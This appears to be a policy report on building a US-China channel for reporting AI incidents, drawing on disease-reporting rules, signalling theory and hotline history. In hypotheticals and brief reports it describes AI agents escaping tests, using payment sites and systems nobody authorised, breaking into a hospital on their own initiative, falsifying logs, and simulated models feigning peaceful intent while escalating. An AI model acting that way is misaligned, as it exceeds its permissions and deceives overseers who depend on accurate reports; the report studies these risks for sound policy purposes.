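The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), are more precise than "forthwith". Governments revised them in 2005, after China had taken months to report the outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. National officials should be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours. If it meets the criteria for reporting, they have 24 hours after the assessment to notify the WHO.

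For most diseases, a government must notify the WHO if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading across borders, and it carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

Suppose an American company's shopping agent starts opening accounts on Chinese and Korean payment sites that nobody told it to use. No money has gone missing, so the harm isn't serious yet, but the behaviour is unexpected and has already spread to two foreign countries. Because the answer to two of the questions is yes, Washington would have to notify Beijing within a day of finishing its assessment. It would not need to decide whether China might block the company's services. Neither Chan's threshold nor California's law would require a message.

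The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins would probably also pass the test, if officials counted any agent that could reach foreign systems as a risk of spread. The test therefore suits early warnings, but it may work less well over time. An escaped agent was unexpected in July 2026. If one escapes every week in 2028, officials could decide that escapes are no longer unexpected and stop reporting events that are just as dangerous.

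Governments have often reported outbreaks late despite the 24-hour rule. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa began in Guinea in December 2013, but the WHO did not receive notice until March 2014, largely because local doctors had not recognised the disease. In December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, later identified as Covid-19, from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations call for at least an acknowledgement within 24 hours.

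Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days other countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American bank might expect similar treatment, since Washington was already considering limits on Chinese open-weight models that summer. Beijing would be more willing to report the break-in if Washington had promised not to use the report itself as grounds for sanctions, though Washington would presumably want to stay free to act on evidence it found by other means.

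The regulations also allow the WHO to ask a government whether rumours and press reports are true. American and Chinese officials could give each other the same right, with 24 hours to acknowledge a question. Beijing could then ask about the Chengdu attack as soon as the hospital's systems went down, and Washington would have to start asking American companies about it.

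## Can a message make intentions clear?

Washington would probably deny ordering the attack on the Chengdu hospital whether or not it had done so. To judge whether the denial is true, Beijing needs something that a guilty government would be unable or unwilling to send.

### Why a denial is cheap

Economists and political scientists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. In fact, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".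 The Germans knew that Russia had reason to sound tough whether or not it meant to fight.

Fearon shows the problem with a simple model. One state decides how much to take from another, which can then accept the loss or go to war. The first state doesn't know how willing the second is to fight, and the second can announce anything it likes before the first decides. If a tough announcement led the first state to take less, even a state that would never fight would make one. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as without it.

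The same reasoning applies after a cyberattack, except that a guilty government wants to look harmless instead of fierce. If Beijing forgave every government that claimed its attack was an accident, every attacker would make that claim.

Fearon allows an exception for states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation. If Washington had sent Beijing dozens of small notices that turned out to be accurate, a lie about the hospital would put that record at risk. Washington might still lie, since a reputation for honesty is most useful when the most is at stake. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* gives another reason why a message can be informative even if a dishonest state could send it just as easily. A threat may damage relations on many other issues, so a state that isn't serious has a reason not to make it. Washington could have a similar reason to avoid a false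 denial if it feared that being caught would also end the tariff truce.

Costless messages also become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar, according to the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In the model, a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on it. The sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies, unless their interests are identical, in which case the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the messages convey nothing, which the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Cheap Talk* call "babbling".

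Suppose the escaped agent has reached up to 100 Chinese hospitals, and only Washington knows how many. Beijing wants to match its response to the true number. Washington fears sanctions and would like Beijing to respond as though the number were 10 lower, but it doesn't want a response so weak that the outage spreads. If Beijing believed any exact number Washington gave, Washington would always give one 10 below the truth, so Beijing can't believe exact numbers.

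In a simple version of the model, where every number is equally likely, Washington can credibly say only whether the number is below or above 70. Beijing treats "below 70" as 35 hospitals and "above 70" as 85, the middle of each range. If the true number is exactly 70, Washington would like a response suited to 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so either message suits it equally well. At any other number, it prefers the true message. If Washington wanted to subtract only 2, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted to subtract 25 or more, it could convey nothing.

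Messages alone should therefore be more useful for describing the damage than for settling who is to blame. Both governments probably want the hospitals working again, but if one of them ordered the attack, they want opposite things from the investigation.

### How much should Beijing change its mind?

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Before hearing from Washington, Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. After a real accident, a government would say "it was an accident" 95% of the time. After a deliberate attack, it would say the same thing 80% of the time and otherwise stay silent, perhaps because it wants the victim to feel threatened. Beijing can combine these figures using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

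(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 27%

The denial has lowered Beijing's estimate by only about three percentage points, because guilty governments send it almost as often as innocent ones.

Now suppose that Beijing asks for evidence it can check, and that 80% of governments would supply it after an accident but only 10% could or would after a deliberate attack. The table applies the same formula to 1,000 imaginary incidents, 300 attacks and 700 accidents.

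| What Beijing receives | Number of attacks | Number of accidents | Chance that it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |
| "It was an accident" | 240 | 665 | 240 ÷ 905 ≈ 27% |
| Silence instead of a denial | 60 | 35 | 60 ÷ 95 ≈ 63% |
| Evidence it can check | 30 | 560 | 30 ÷ 590 ≈ 5% |
| No evidence, although it asked | 270 | 140 | 270 ÷ 410 ≈ 66% |

If Washington is innocent, it should say something, because silence more than doubles Beijing's suspicion. In the first hour, however, silence may suggest an accident, because an innocent government may not yet know what happened. OpenAI needed about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, while a government that ordered an attack can prepare its story beforehand. If half of the innocent governments had nothing to say in the first hour, silence would follow 350 accidents and 60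 attacks, and Beijing should lower its estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate to about 15%. Washington would probably do best to reply immediately that it is investigating and say when it will report back, which would avoid both a suspicious silence and a denial that it might have to withdraw.

The result also depends on how suspicious Beijing is to begin with. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1968 article, *Hypotheses on Misperception*, that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. If Beijing started at 60% instead of 30%, the denial would leave it at about 56% and the evidence at about 16%. Jervis didn't think leaders should always correct for this tendency, because mistaking an enemy for a friend can do more harm than an unnecessary quarrel. A leader who sees a 16% chance that a rival is attacking hospitals might reasonably keep preparing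 for another attack.

### What evidence would an attacker struggle to supply?

A costly signal is one that a sender with bad intentions would have to give up too much to send. In *Robert Jervis*, Snyder credits Jervis with an early version of this idea, which distinguished signals that anyone can easily send from "indices", which are hard to fake because faking them would take too great a sacrifice or because they are too much a part of what the sender is.

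Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance to mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands with a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. A denial through a confidential channel does neither. It would be more credible if the president repeated it on television and promised to show Congress the records, because the president would have more to lose if it were false. How much more is uncertain, given that Trump has openly said the United States spies on China. Xi doesn't have to win a national election, and Fearon's earlier paper suggests that leaders who are perfectly secure at home have to put something else at risk, such as their international reputation.

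Evidence can also help. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum and disclosures that the receiver can verify, where the sender can withhold information but can't lie, as the other. The records of an AI incident would fall somewhere in between, because Beijing could check some of them and would have to take others on trust.

Logs of the agent's route through the network would help the hospital's engineers, but Beijing could infer little about intentions from them, since a deliberate attacker would have the same logs. It would learn more from the agent's original instructions, the plan for the test it escaped from, and the messages staff exchanged when they noticed the escape. A government could forge these documents, but convincing forgeries would have to match both the traces in Chengdu and any copies held by outsiders, such as the data centre's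 owner. Records that a government shares honestly can also mislead, because agents can falsify logs, as OpenAI's did in July.

Shutting down the agent is quicker, and Beijing can partly confirm it by watching the traffic stop. But an attacker who wanted an outage could also stop once the hospital was down. The shutdown would be more convincing if Washington also suspended the company's other tests of similar agents, because a suspension would cost an innocent developer money but might force a guilty government to abandon an operation it wanted to continue.

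Help with repairs may be the best evidence in this case. Washington could send the keys to any files the agent locked and a list of everything the agent changed. To give this help, an attacker who wanted the hospital out of action would have to undo the attack, but a spy who had already copied the patient records would lose much less.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested four kinds of costly signal in experiments and found that all of them could improve credibility when the costs were high. A signal's value to Beijing depends on whether the cost is higher for a guilty government than for an innocent one. If 40% of attackers, rather than 10%, could supply the evidence in the table, receiving it would lower Beijing's estimate only to about 18%.

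### Why an innocent government may refuse

An innocent government also takes risks when it shares this kind of evidence. The agent's instructions may reveal how an American company tests its best models, and the data centre's records may contain other customers' private information. A description of how the agent escaped could help someone else release one on purpose. The data centre might also host a secret American operation unrelated to the hospital. *Decoding Intentions*, a summary of work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that costly signals about AI involve tensions between transparency, privacy and security.

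It is harder to make a reassurance believable than a threat. A government that means to fight may lose little by mobilising troops, because it would need them anyway, but one that has had an accident might have to reveal secrets it would rather keep to show that it was an accident.

A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than the table suggests. If only 30% of innocent governments were willing to open their records, a refusal would raise Beijing's estimate to about 36% instead of 66%. Beijing needs to know which secrets Washington would protect even if it were innocent, and the two governments could discuss this before an incident. CSET recommends rehearsing costly signals with competitors as well as allies, and the two countries could do this in the scenario exercises that Xiao proposed.

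### What AI adds to the problem

It may be hard to tell where an attack came from. A country that fires a nuclear missile can't expect to hide it from launch-detection satellites and forensic investigators, but AI might make some attacks easier to hide, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Tracing an attack to a server in Virginia shows only that somebody used that server. A criminal in a third country might have rented it, or another government might have chosen it to start a quarrel between the United States and China. The US officials who answer the channel might then admit to an American accident that never happened, or sincerely deny an attack that a US agency had ordered without telling them.

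Beijing may also have too little time to find out, as Xiao warned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that some military automation may shorten that time further, and that automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information could interact to cause escalation. Washington could send a denial within minutes but might need days to collect convincing records. If Chinese defensive systems automatically attacked the server in Virginia, Washington would have a second incident to explain, this one on US soil, before it had explained the one at the hospital. The hospital can disconnect its systems before anyone establishes who was responsible, so Beijing can wait for the evidence before any retaliation.

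An AI agent may have acted without orders from anyone in authority. Jervis found that leaders tend to see other governments as more centralised and disciplined than they are. In the late 1880s, American and German representatives in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government assumed that its own representatives were following instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy. An AI agent could cause the same mistake, and the government responsible for it would have no disobedient official to recall.

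The choice between "accident" and "attack" can also be too simple. An American agency might order an agent to read files at a Chinese insurance company, and the agent might decide by itself to break into the hospital's computers to get them. Washington could truthfully say that nobody had ordered an attack on a hospital, but Beijing would be right to consider this answer incomplete, because the agency had ordered the operation that led to the break-in.

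"Our AI did it" is therefore a convenient excuse, and every real accident makes it more convincing. If accidents became so common that only 100 of the 1,000 incidents were deliberate, Beijing would put the chance of an attack at about 9% after hearing the usual denial. That estimate would be right on average, but a government could still hide an occasional attack among the accidents. The excuse would be less useful if both governments expected the same shutdown and help with repairs regardless of who was responsible.

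An excuse can prevent a fight even if nobody believes it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which mainly examines wars fought through smaller allies, suggests that deniability could limit escalation. Beijing might doubt Washington's story but accept it in public because it wants neither a war nor the embarrassment of leaving an attack unanswered. But if Washington was guilty, it might learn that the excuse works.

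The same paper warns that AI-generated disinformation could make communication harder in a crisis, though AI might also improve early warning. A fake recording of an American general boasting about the hospital could spread online within minutes. Even cheap talk would have some value then, because Beijing could ask over a secure, known channel whether the recording was real. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the answer, but it would know who had given it.

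Honest messages can also fail because the two sides understand them differently. Jervis recounts that on 27 November 1941, Washington told General Walter Short, the American commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short thought it meant sabotage, even though he and the senders belonged to the same army and spoke the same language. If Washington tells Beijing that an AI agent is "contained", it should say whether it has stopped every copy or only closed the account that launched them.

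### What exercises and simulations have found

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) described four exercises that the American research organisation RAND ran on a similar problem. In each two-hour session, ten to 16 players acted as senior security officials advising the US president. They first faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. In the second round, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out.

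The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they made rapid attribution a priority. They also recognised that the government would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour.

This supports the idea that evidence about the culprit could change what a government does. It is weaker evidence on whether a foreign government's message would be enough, since the players all advised the American president. Four sessions with selected participants can reveal problems in a plan, but not how often real leaders would make a particular choice.

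*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used AI models instead of people. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models announced an intention and separately chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model's side knew the change was unintended. Beijing would likewise not know whether the hospital attack was intended.

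The models sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing aggressive moves. One model judged that its rival's mismatched signals suggested "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control", and recommended assuming deception. An escaped agent would create the same kind of mismatch between what a government says and what it seems to do.

Payne found that threats more often led to further escalation than to compliance. No model ever withdrew or gave in to its opponent's demands, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. Deadlines also had a large effect on who won. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% without a time limit to 33% with one.

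*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, all five language models tested escalated simulated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Payne also cites a study from the same year in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario and were easily influenced by how researchers framed it.

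None of this shows how Trump or Xi would behave, or how a model would behave with different instructions. It is more relevant to officials who use AI to sort through evidence in a hurry. If Beijing used a model with similar tendencies to assess the hospital attack, it might get an estimate of 60% that the attack was deliberate, where a human analyst would say 30%. Washington would then need much better evidence to reassure Beijing to the same degree.

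Automation may also affect how believable a government's statements are. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, as Payne describes them, suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control. Promises of restraint would presumably be less credible for the same reason. For example, Washington can't convincingly promise no more attacks if its officials can't stop the system carrying them out.

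### Can a message explain long-term aims?

Logs can help establish what happened in Chengdu on a particular day, but not what a government will do with its AI several years later. Beijing and Washington might each worry that the other has a secret project to build AI too powerful to defend against.

A denial is again easy to make, but evidence to support it is much harder to find. If Washington opened one laboratory to Chinese visitors, that would not show that there were no others. The two governments could also inspect each other's data centres, but they would first have to agree on what to look for and whether to accept any limits on development.

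Even a government's open actions may be ambiguous. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that governments and companies can cheaply adapt civilian AI models for military use, which makes it difficult to infer a state's intentions from the models it builds. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair them or an army exploit them.

Jervis described a similar difficulty from 1940, when Britain and Norway detected German ships heading north. They thought the ships were trying to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' initial course fitted this theory, but it also fitted the invasion of Norway that followed. Jervis noted that the longer two plans share a route, the more information an observer needs to tell them apart. A country that wants AI for medicine and one that wants a decisive military advantage might both spend years buying chips,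 building data centres and guarding their research.

This can make even defensive plans look threatening. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when a state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. According to Snyder, Jervis thought the dilemma was less severe when defence was easier than attack, especially if states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. States often can't make that distinction with AI models. AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sees the same pattern between the United States and China, where the harder each seeks security through a technological lead, the more insecure both may become.

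A government's aims can also change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It argues that the greater danger comes from commitment problems, which arise when a state can't guarantee that it will keep a bargain later. China might attack before the United States gained a decisive lead, even if it believed that Washington had no current hostile plans. Better evidence about present intentions wouldn't solve this problem, though the argument is theoretical and assumes that such a lead is possible and that China would see it coming. In Lima in 2024, Sullivan couldn't say that the next administration would continue the AI talks, so he could hardly have promised how it would use a decisive advantage.

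## What do earlier hotlines show?

Messages sent over the lines between Washington and Moscow usually got through, though they didn't always ease tensions. American officials trying to reach Beijing have often got no answer. The Chinese record matters more for AI, because the White House wants an AI channel like those it already has with China in other fields, as a senior American official told reporters in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times.

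### The Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes waited many hours for each other's messages. At one point Kennedy's advisers had to guess Moscow's intentions from two contradictory letters. *NUCLEAR HOTLINES* (Miller, 2020) recounts that earlier proposals for a direct line had failed, but after the crisis the two governments agreed on one within months. The line opened on 30 August 1963.

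The Moscow-Washington hotline connected teleprinters. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that the negotiators rejected a telephone because it risked hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations. A written message gave leaders more time to think before they replied. Maranzani reports that staff have tested the line every hour since it opened.

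US and Soviet leaders first used their hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The department's archive copy of the reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, shows that President Lyndon Johnson approved it at 8:47 and that it arrived in Moscow at 8:59. The Americans took most of an hour to settle on the text and two minutes to transmit it.

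The two sides exchanged 20 messages in six days. One resembles a warning about an AI incident. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, in what Israel called a mistake. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Soviet forces could have seen the aircraft, and without the message they might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* lists the explanation of American fleet movements among the line's successes.

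The exchange on 10 June was less reassuring. Israeli troops were still advancing in Syria, and Kosygin complained that Johnson's assurances about Israel did not match events. He threatened military action that could lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the US 6th Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller thinks the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. The fighting ended that day, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights. Johnson later told Kosygin that their messages had helped. That is plausible, but the effect of the messages is hard to separate from that of Israel's decision to stop. Neither side had used the line from 12 May to 4 June, when the superpowers might still have prevented the war.

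Presidents later also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger recalled sending a message during the 1971 India-Pakistan war "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which leaders used the hotline during the Cold War. They consider it a poor way to negotiate in a crisis because leaders exchanged messages faster than diplomats could gather the facts. An AI channel could have the same problem if Washington forwarded a developer's first guess before anyone had checked it.

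### Ships, missile launches and a cyber warning

American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other in the 1960s and sometimes collided. A captain couldn't always tell harassment from the start of an attack. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to keep clear of each other and prohibited mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. It also established signals for crews to announce what they were about to do.

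Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them. The navies kept the agreement going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Serious incidents became rarer, though probably not only because of the rules, since neither navy wanted to lose ships in a collision. The rules also let naval officers settle disputes that political leaders might have found harder to drop.

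In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Staff there work around the clock and exchange written notices in fixed formats, for instance about missile launches, which the other side might otherwise mistake for an attack. By early 2023 the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended the treaty that February, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Even with relations that bad, Russia still had a reason to keep the United States from misreading a test, and it said it would go on announcing ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

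In 2013, Obama and Putin extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. They also arranged for their countries' computer emergency teams to exchange technical information, and set up a phone line between senior security officials. This is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel.

The Obama administration used the centres to send a cyber warning on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. It had already publicly accused Russia of directing the theft of emails from Democratic politicians and organisations. In the new message, it said it had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia aimed at American election systems, and that interference was unacceptable. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, with a denial.

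The link delivered both the warning and the answer, but it is unclear whether the warning changed anything. American officials saw no major attack on voting systems on election day, though Russia may not have planned one. WikiLeaks had already published many of the stolen emails before the US sent the warning. If the US government had ordered the attack on the Chengdu hospital, Beijing could likewise expect an AI channel to bring quick confirmation that its message had arrived, followed by a denial.

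### American calls to Beijing

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998 so that their officers could discuss safety at sea and in the air. That April they announced a secure telephone line between their presidents. The first serious test came in May 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three Chinese journalists. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), China's leader, Jiang Zemin, refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. In one respect this is the most worrying precedent for Chengdu, because the Americans wanted to explain an accident and the leader of the injured country did not want to listen.

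On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. Freeman and McFarland write that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, while Pacific Forum puts the delay at 24 hours and notes that the presidential hotline was not in use. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. Diplomats eventually settled the matter with a carefully worded letter, signed by the ambassador, saying that the United States was "very sorry". The crew went home after 11 days in detention.

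After years of American requests, the two militaries agreed in 2008 to open a defence telephone link. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser at the Pentagon, recalled in The Independent that when the Americans called on the link, "No one answered. It just rang." Officials spoke about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the link, said in Fortune (2023) that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. But if the Americans raised anything sensitive, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen".

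The link did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a crisis with China before the presidential election, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland partly credit Track 2 contacts, who had told the Pentagon what Beijing was worried about.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Neither Milley nor the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could reach his Chinese counterpart. Beijing cancelled military talks, including those on maritime safety, and suspended cooperation on illegal drugs, cross-border crime and climate change. A channel can therefore be cut off even if its subject is practical and both countries benefit from it.

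Six months later, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin tried the defence link, but Beijing refused his call and said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. RSIS argues that a quick call could have prevented an unnecessary crisis. That seems too much to expect of a call made after the Americans had destroyed the balloon. A Chinese warning when the balloon first drifted towards American airspace would have been more likely to prevent the crisis.

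### Military contacts in 2026

At their Woodside summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. Defence policy talks resumed in Washington in January 2024 (Breaking Defense, *‘Important step’: US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze*, 2024), and maritime talks followed.

The Pentagon had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade. Officials noticed less unsafe behaviour as contacts resumed, according to Joint Base San Antonio, an American military site. Warmer political relations may explain both the safer behaviour and the resumed contacts. China's defence minister still declined to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, in November 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

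By July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, was describing communication between the two militaries as "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026). In late summer Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, met in Canada with General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. The meeting ended a two-year gap in talks between regional commanders.

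A US-China military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's defence ministry counts this as the group's fourth meeting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* called it the first meeting of a new group, but an American statement carried by Defense-Aerospace confirms that the group first met in October 2020, by video. Four meetings in six years is not many for a group meant to help the two militaries talk quickly.

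The memorandum on crisis communication that Beijing announced in September was still unfinished in early December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In the past, Washington usually asked for such arrangements and Beijing hesitated. This time Beijing is keen, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about what the document should cover, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, which summarises South China Morning Post reporting. Experts cited in that summary think the existing arrangements suit accidental encounters between ships or aircraft, but not a major crisis.

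All this contact has taken place while Trump and Xi were on good terms, so it reveals little about whether anyone would answer during a quarrel.

### Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to speak to foreigners in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland write that these officials wait for the leaders to decide on a response, and that a junior official who talked directly to the Americans could face accusations of foreign influence.

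Sedney dealt with staff who could accept holiday greetings but not discuss anything sensitive, and even the defence minister may lack authority. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* (2024) notes that the minister, Dong Jun, did not belong to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Before a conversation, one side also had to give notice, the other had to agree to talk, and the two then had to set a time. The procedure allowed 48 hours for a response.

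Centralisation is a better explanation for delays than for refusals. Beijing announced the suspension of talks in 2022 and gave a reason for rejecting Austin's call in 2023, so someone with authority had made a decision. China has also given local commanders more freedom on its disputed border with India, where at least six lines let brigade and battalion commanders speak immediately. These lines haven't kept the border peaceful (at least 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash there in June 2020), but they show that Beijing can delegate when it wants to.

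Chinese leaders object to American ships and aircraft patrolling close to China's coast, and they may also worry that a reliable hotline would encourage more patrols. If a phone call could quickly settle any accident, each patrol would be less risky for Washington. Freeman and McFarland compare hotlines, as Beijing sees them, to seat belts that encourage drivers to speed.

Hu Bo, who directs a maritime strategy centre at Peking University, writes that major powers in a crisis want to prevent incidents, but also to limit the adversary with few resources and keep their own military freedom. He also argues that China, as the weaker military power, can't be as open as the United States. Hu has still proposed a hotline between the two countries' regional commanders.

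Some Chinese experts describe silence as a tactic. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve", and that this pressure is meant to prevent accidental escalation. Beijing has treated other countries similarly. It ignored calls from the Philippines during a 2023 maritime dispute, but agreed to a new naval hotline with Vietnam, with which it had better relations. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of China's National Defense University doubt that measures such as hotlines can resolve the deeper conflicts between two countries.

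Punishment best explains Beijing's silence in 2022 and 2023, because Beijing more or less said that was the reason. Slow, centralised decision-making more likely explains the first hours of silence in 2001. The worry about encouraging patrols helps explain why Washington needed years to negotiate the defence link, but it is harder to connect with any particular missed call.

The Jamestown Foundation concludes that Beijing stays silent when it sees no immediate danger of escalation, and answers when it does. The 2020 call fits this theory, since Chinese leaders feared an attack and wanted to hear from Milley. But American officials would be unwise to rely on the theory during a crisis, because if nobody in Beijing answers, they can't tell whether the leaders are calm or a duty officer is still seeking instructions.

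Beijing might have more reason to answer an AI hotline. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably see American laboratories, not Chinese ones, as the likeliest source of an uncontrollable model. If so, they would expect to receive most of the warnings. They could also object that a warning after each escape makes it easier for American companies to continue risky tests. This objection resembles the one about naval patrols, but an unanswered call about AI could leave Chinese hospitals exposed.

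### Which features helped?

The table compares the lines by the features that seem most relevant to an AI channel.

| Line | Regular traffic | Form | Who could reply | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Hourly tests | Written | The leaders | Messages arrived fast in 1967, but included threats |
| US-Soviet incidents at sea, 1972 | Signals between ships and yearly reviews | Signals and formal complaints | Naval officers | The navies kept it going through political crises |
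| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Thousands of notices | Written, in fixed formats | Duty staff, on routine matters | Russia kept its promise of launch notices separate from the suspended treaty |
| US-Russian cyber link, 2013 | Little public information | Written, with a separate phone line | Senior officials | Moscow confirmed receipt in a day and later denied the accusation |
| US-China leaders' line, 1998 | None known | Voice | The leaders | No use in the 2001 collision |
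| US-China defence link, 2008 | Tests, greetings and routine calls | Voice, later also video | Senior officials, after approval | It worked in 2020, but Beijing refused a call in 2023 |
| China-India border lines | Contact over local incidents | Voice | Local commanders | Commanders could talk at once, but soldiers still fought |

Authority to reply looks like the most important feature of a hotline. The defence link had regular traffic, but the people who answered the phone couldn't discuss bad news. Regular traffic seems to help more when the messages have some substance, as they did at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where each notice could prevent a misunderstanding. Technical knowledge helped the navies, because an officer who has commanded a ship can judge whether another captain's manoeuvre was dangerous. Written messages reduce the risk of mistranslation and give a junior official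 something to pass to superiors.

Seven lines are too few to prove any of this. The features also tend to occur together, and the lines with most of them connected the United States and the Soviet Union, which had nearly fought a nuclear war over Cuba. Fear of another such crisis may have mattered more than the choice of a teleprinter. Beijing took Milley's call in 2020 but refused Austin's in 2023 on the same link, with the same equipment, so its motives had changed.

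The public record is also lopsided. Most accounts of Chinese silence come from Americans, who have reason to mention unanswered calls. A successful call may stay secret, as Milley's did until 2021.

### What could an AI channel copy?

An AI channel could easily use written messages. Freeman and McFarland support a proposal by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a text line that lets an official acknowledge a message without formally replying. After the Chengdu attack, a duty officer in Beijing could confirm within minutes that Washington's warning had arrived, without waiting for a senior official to decide whether China accepted the explanation.

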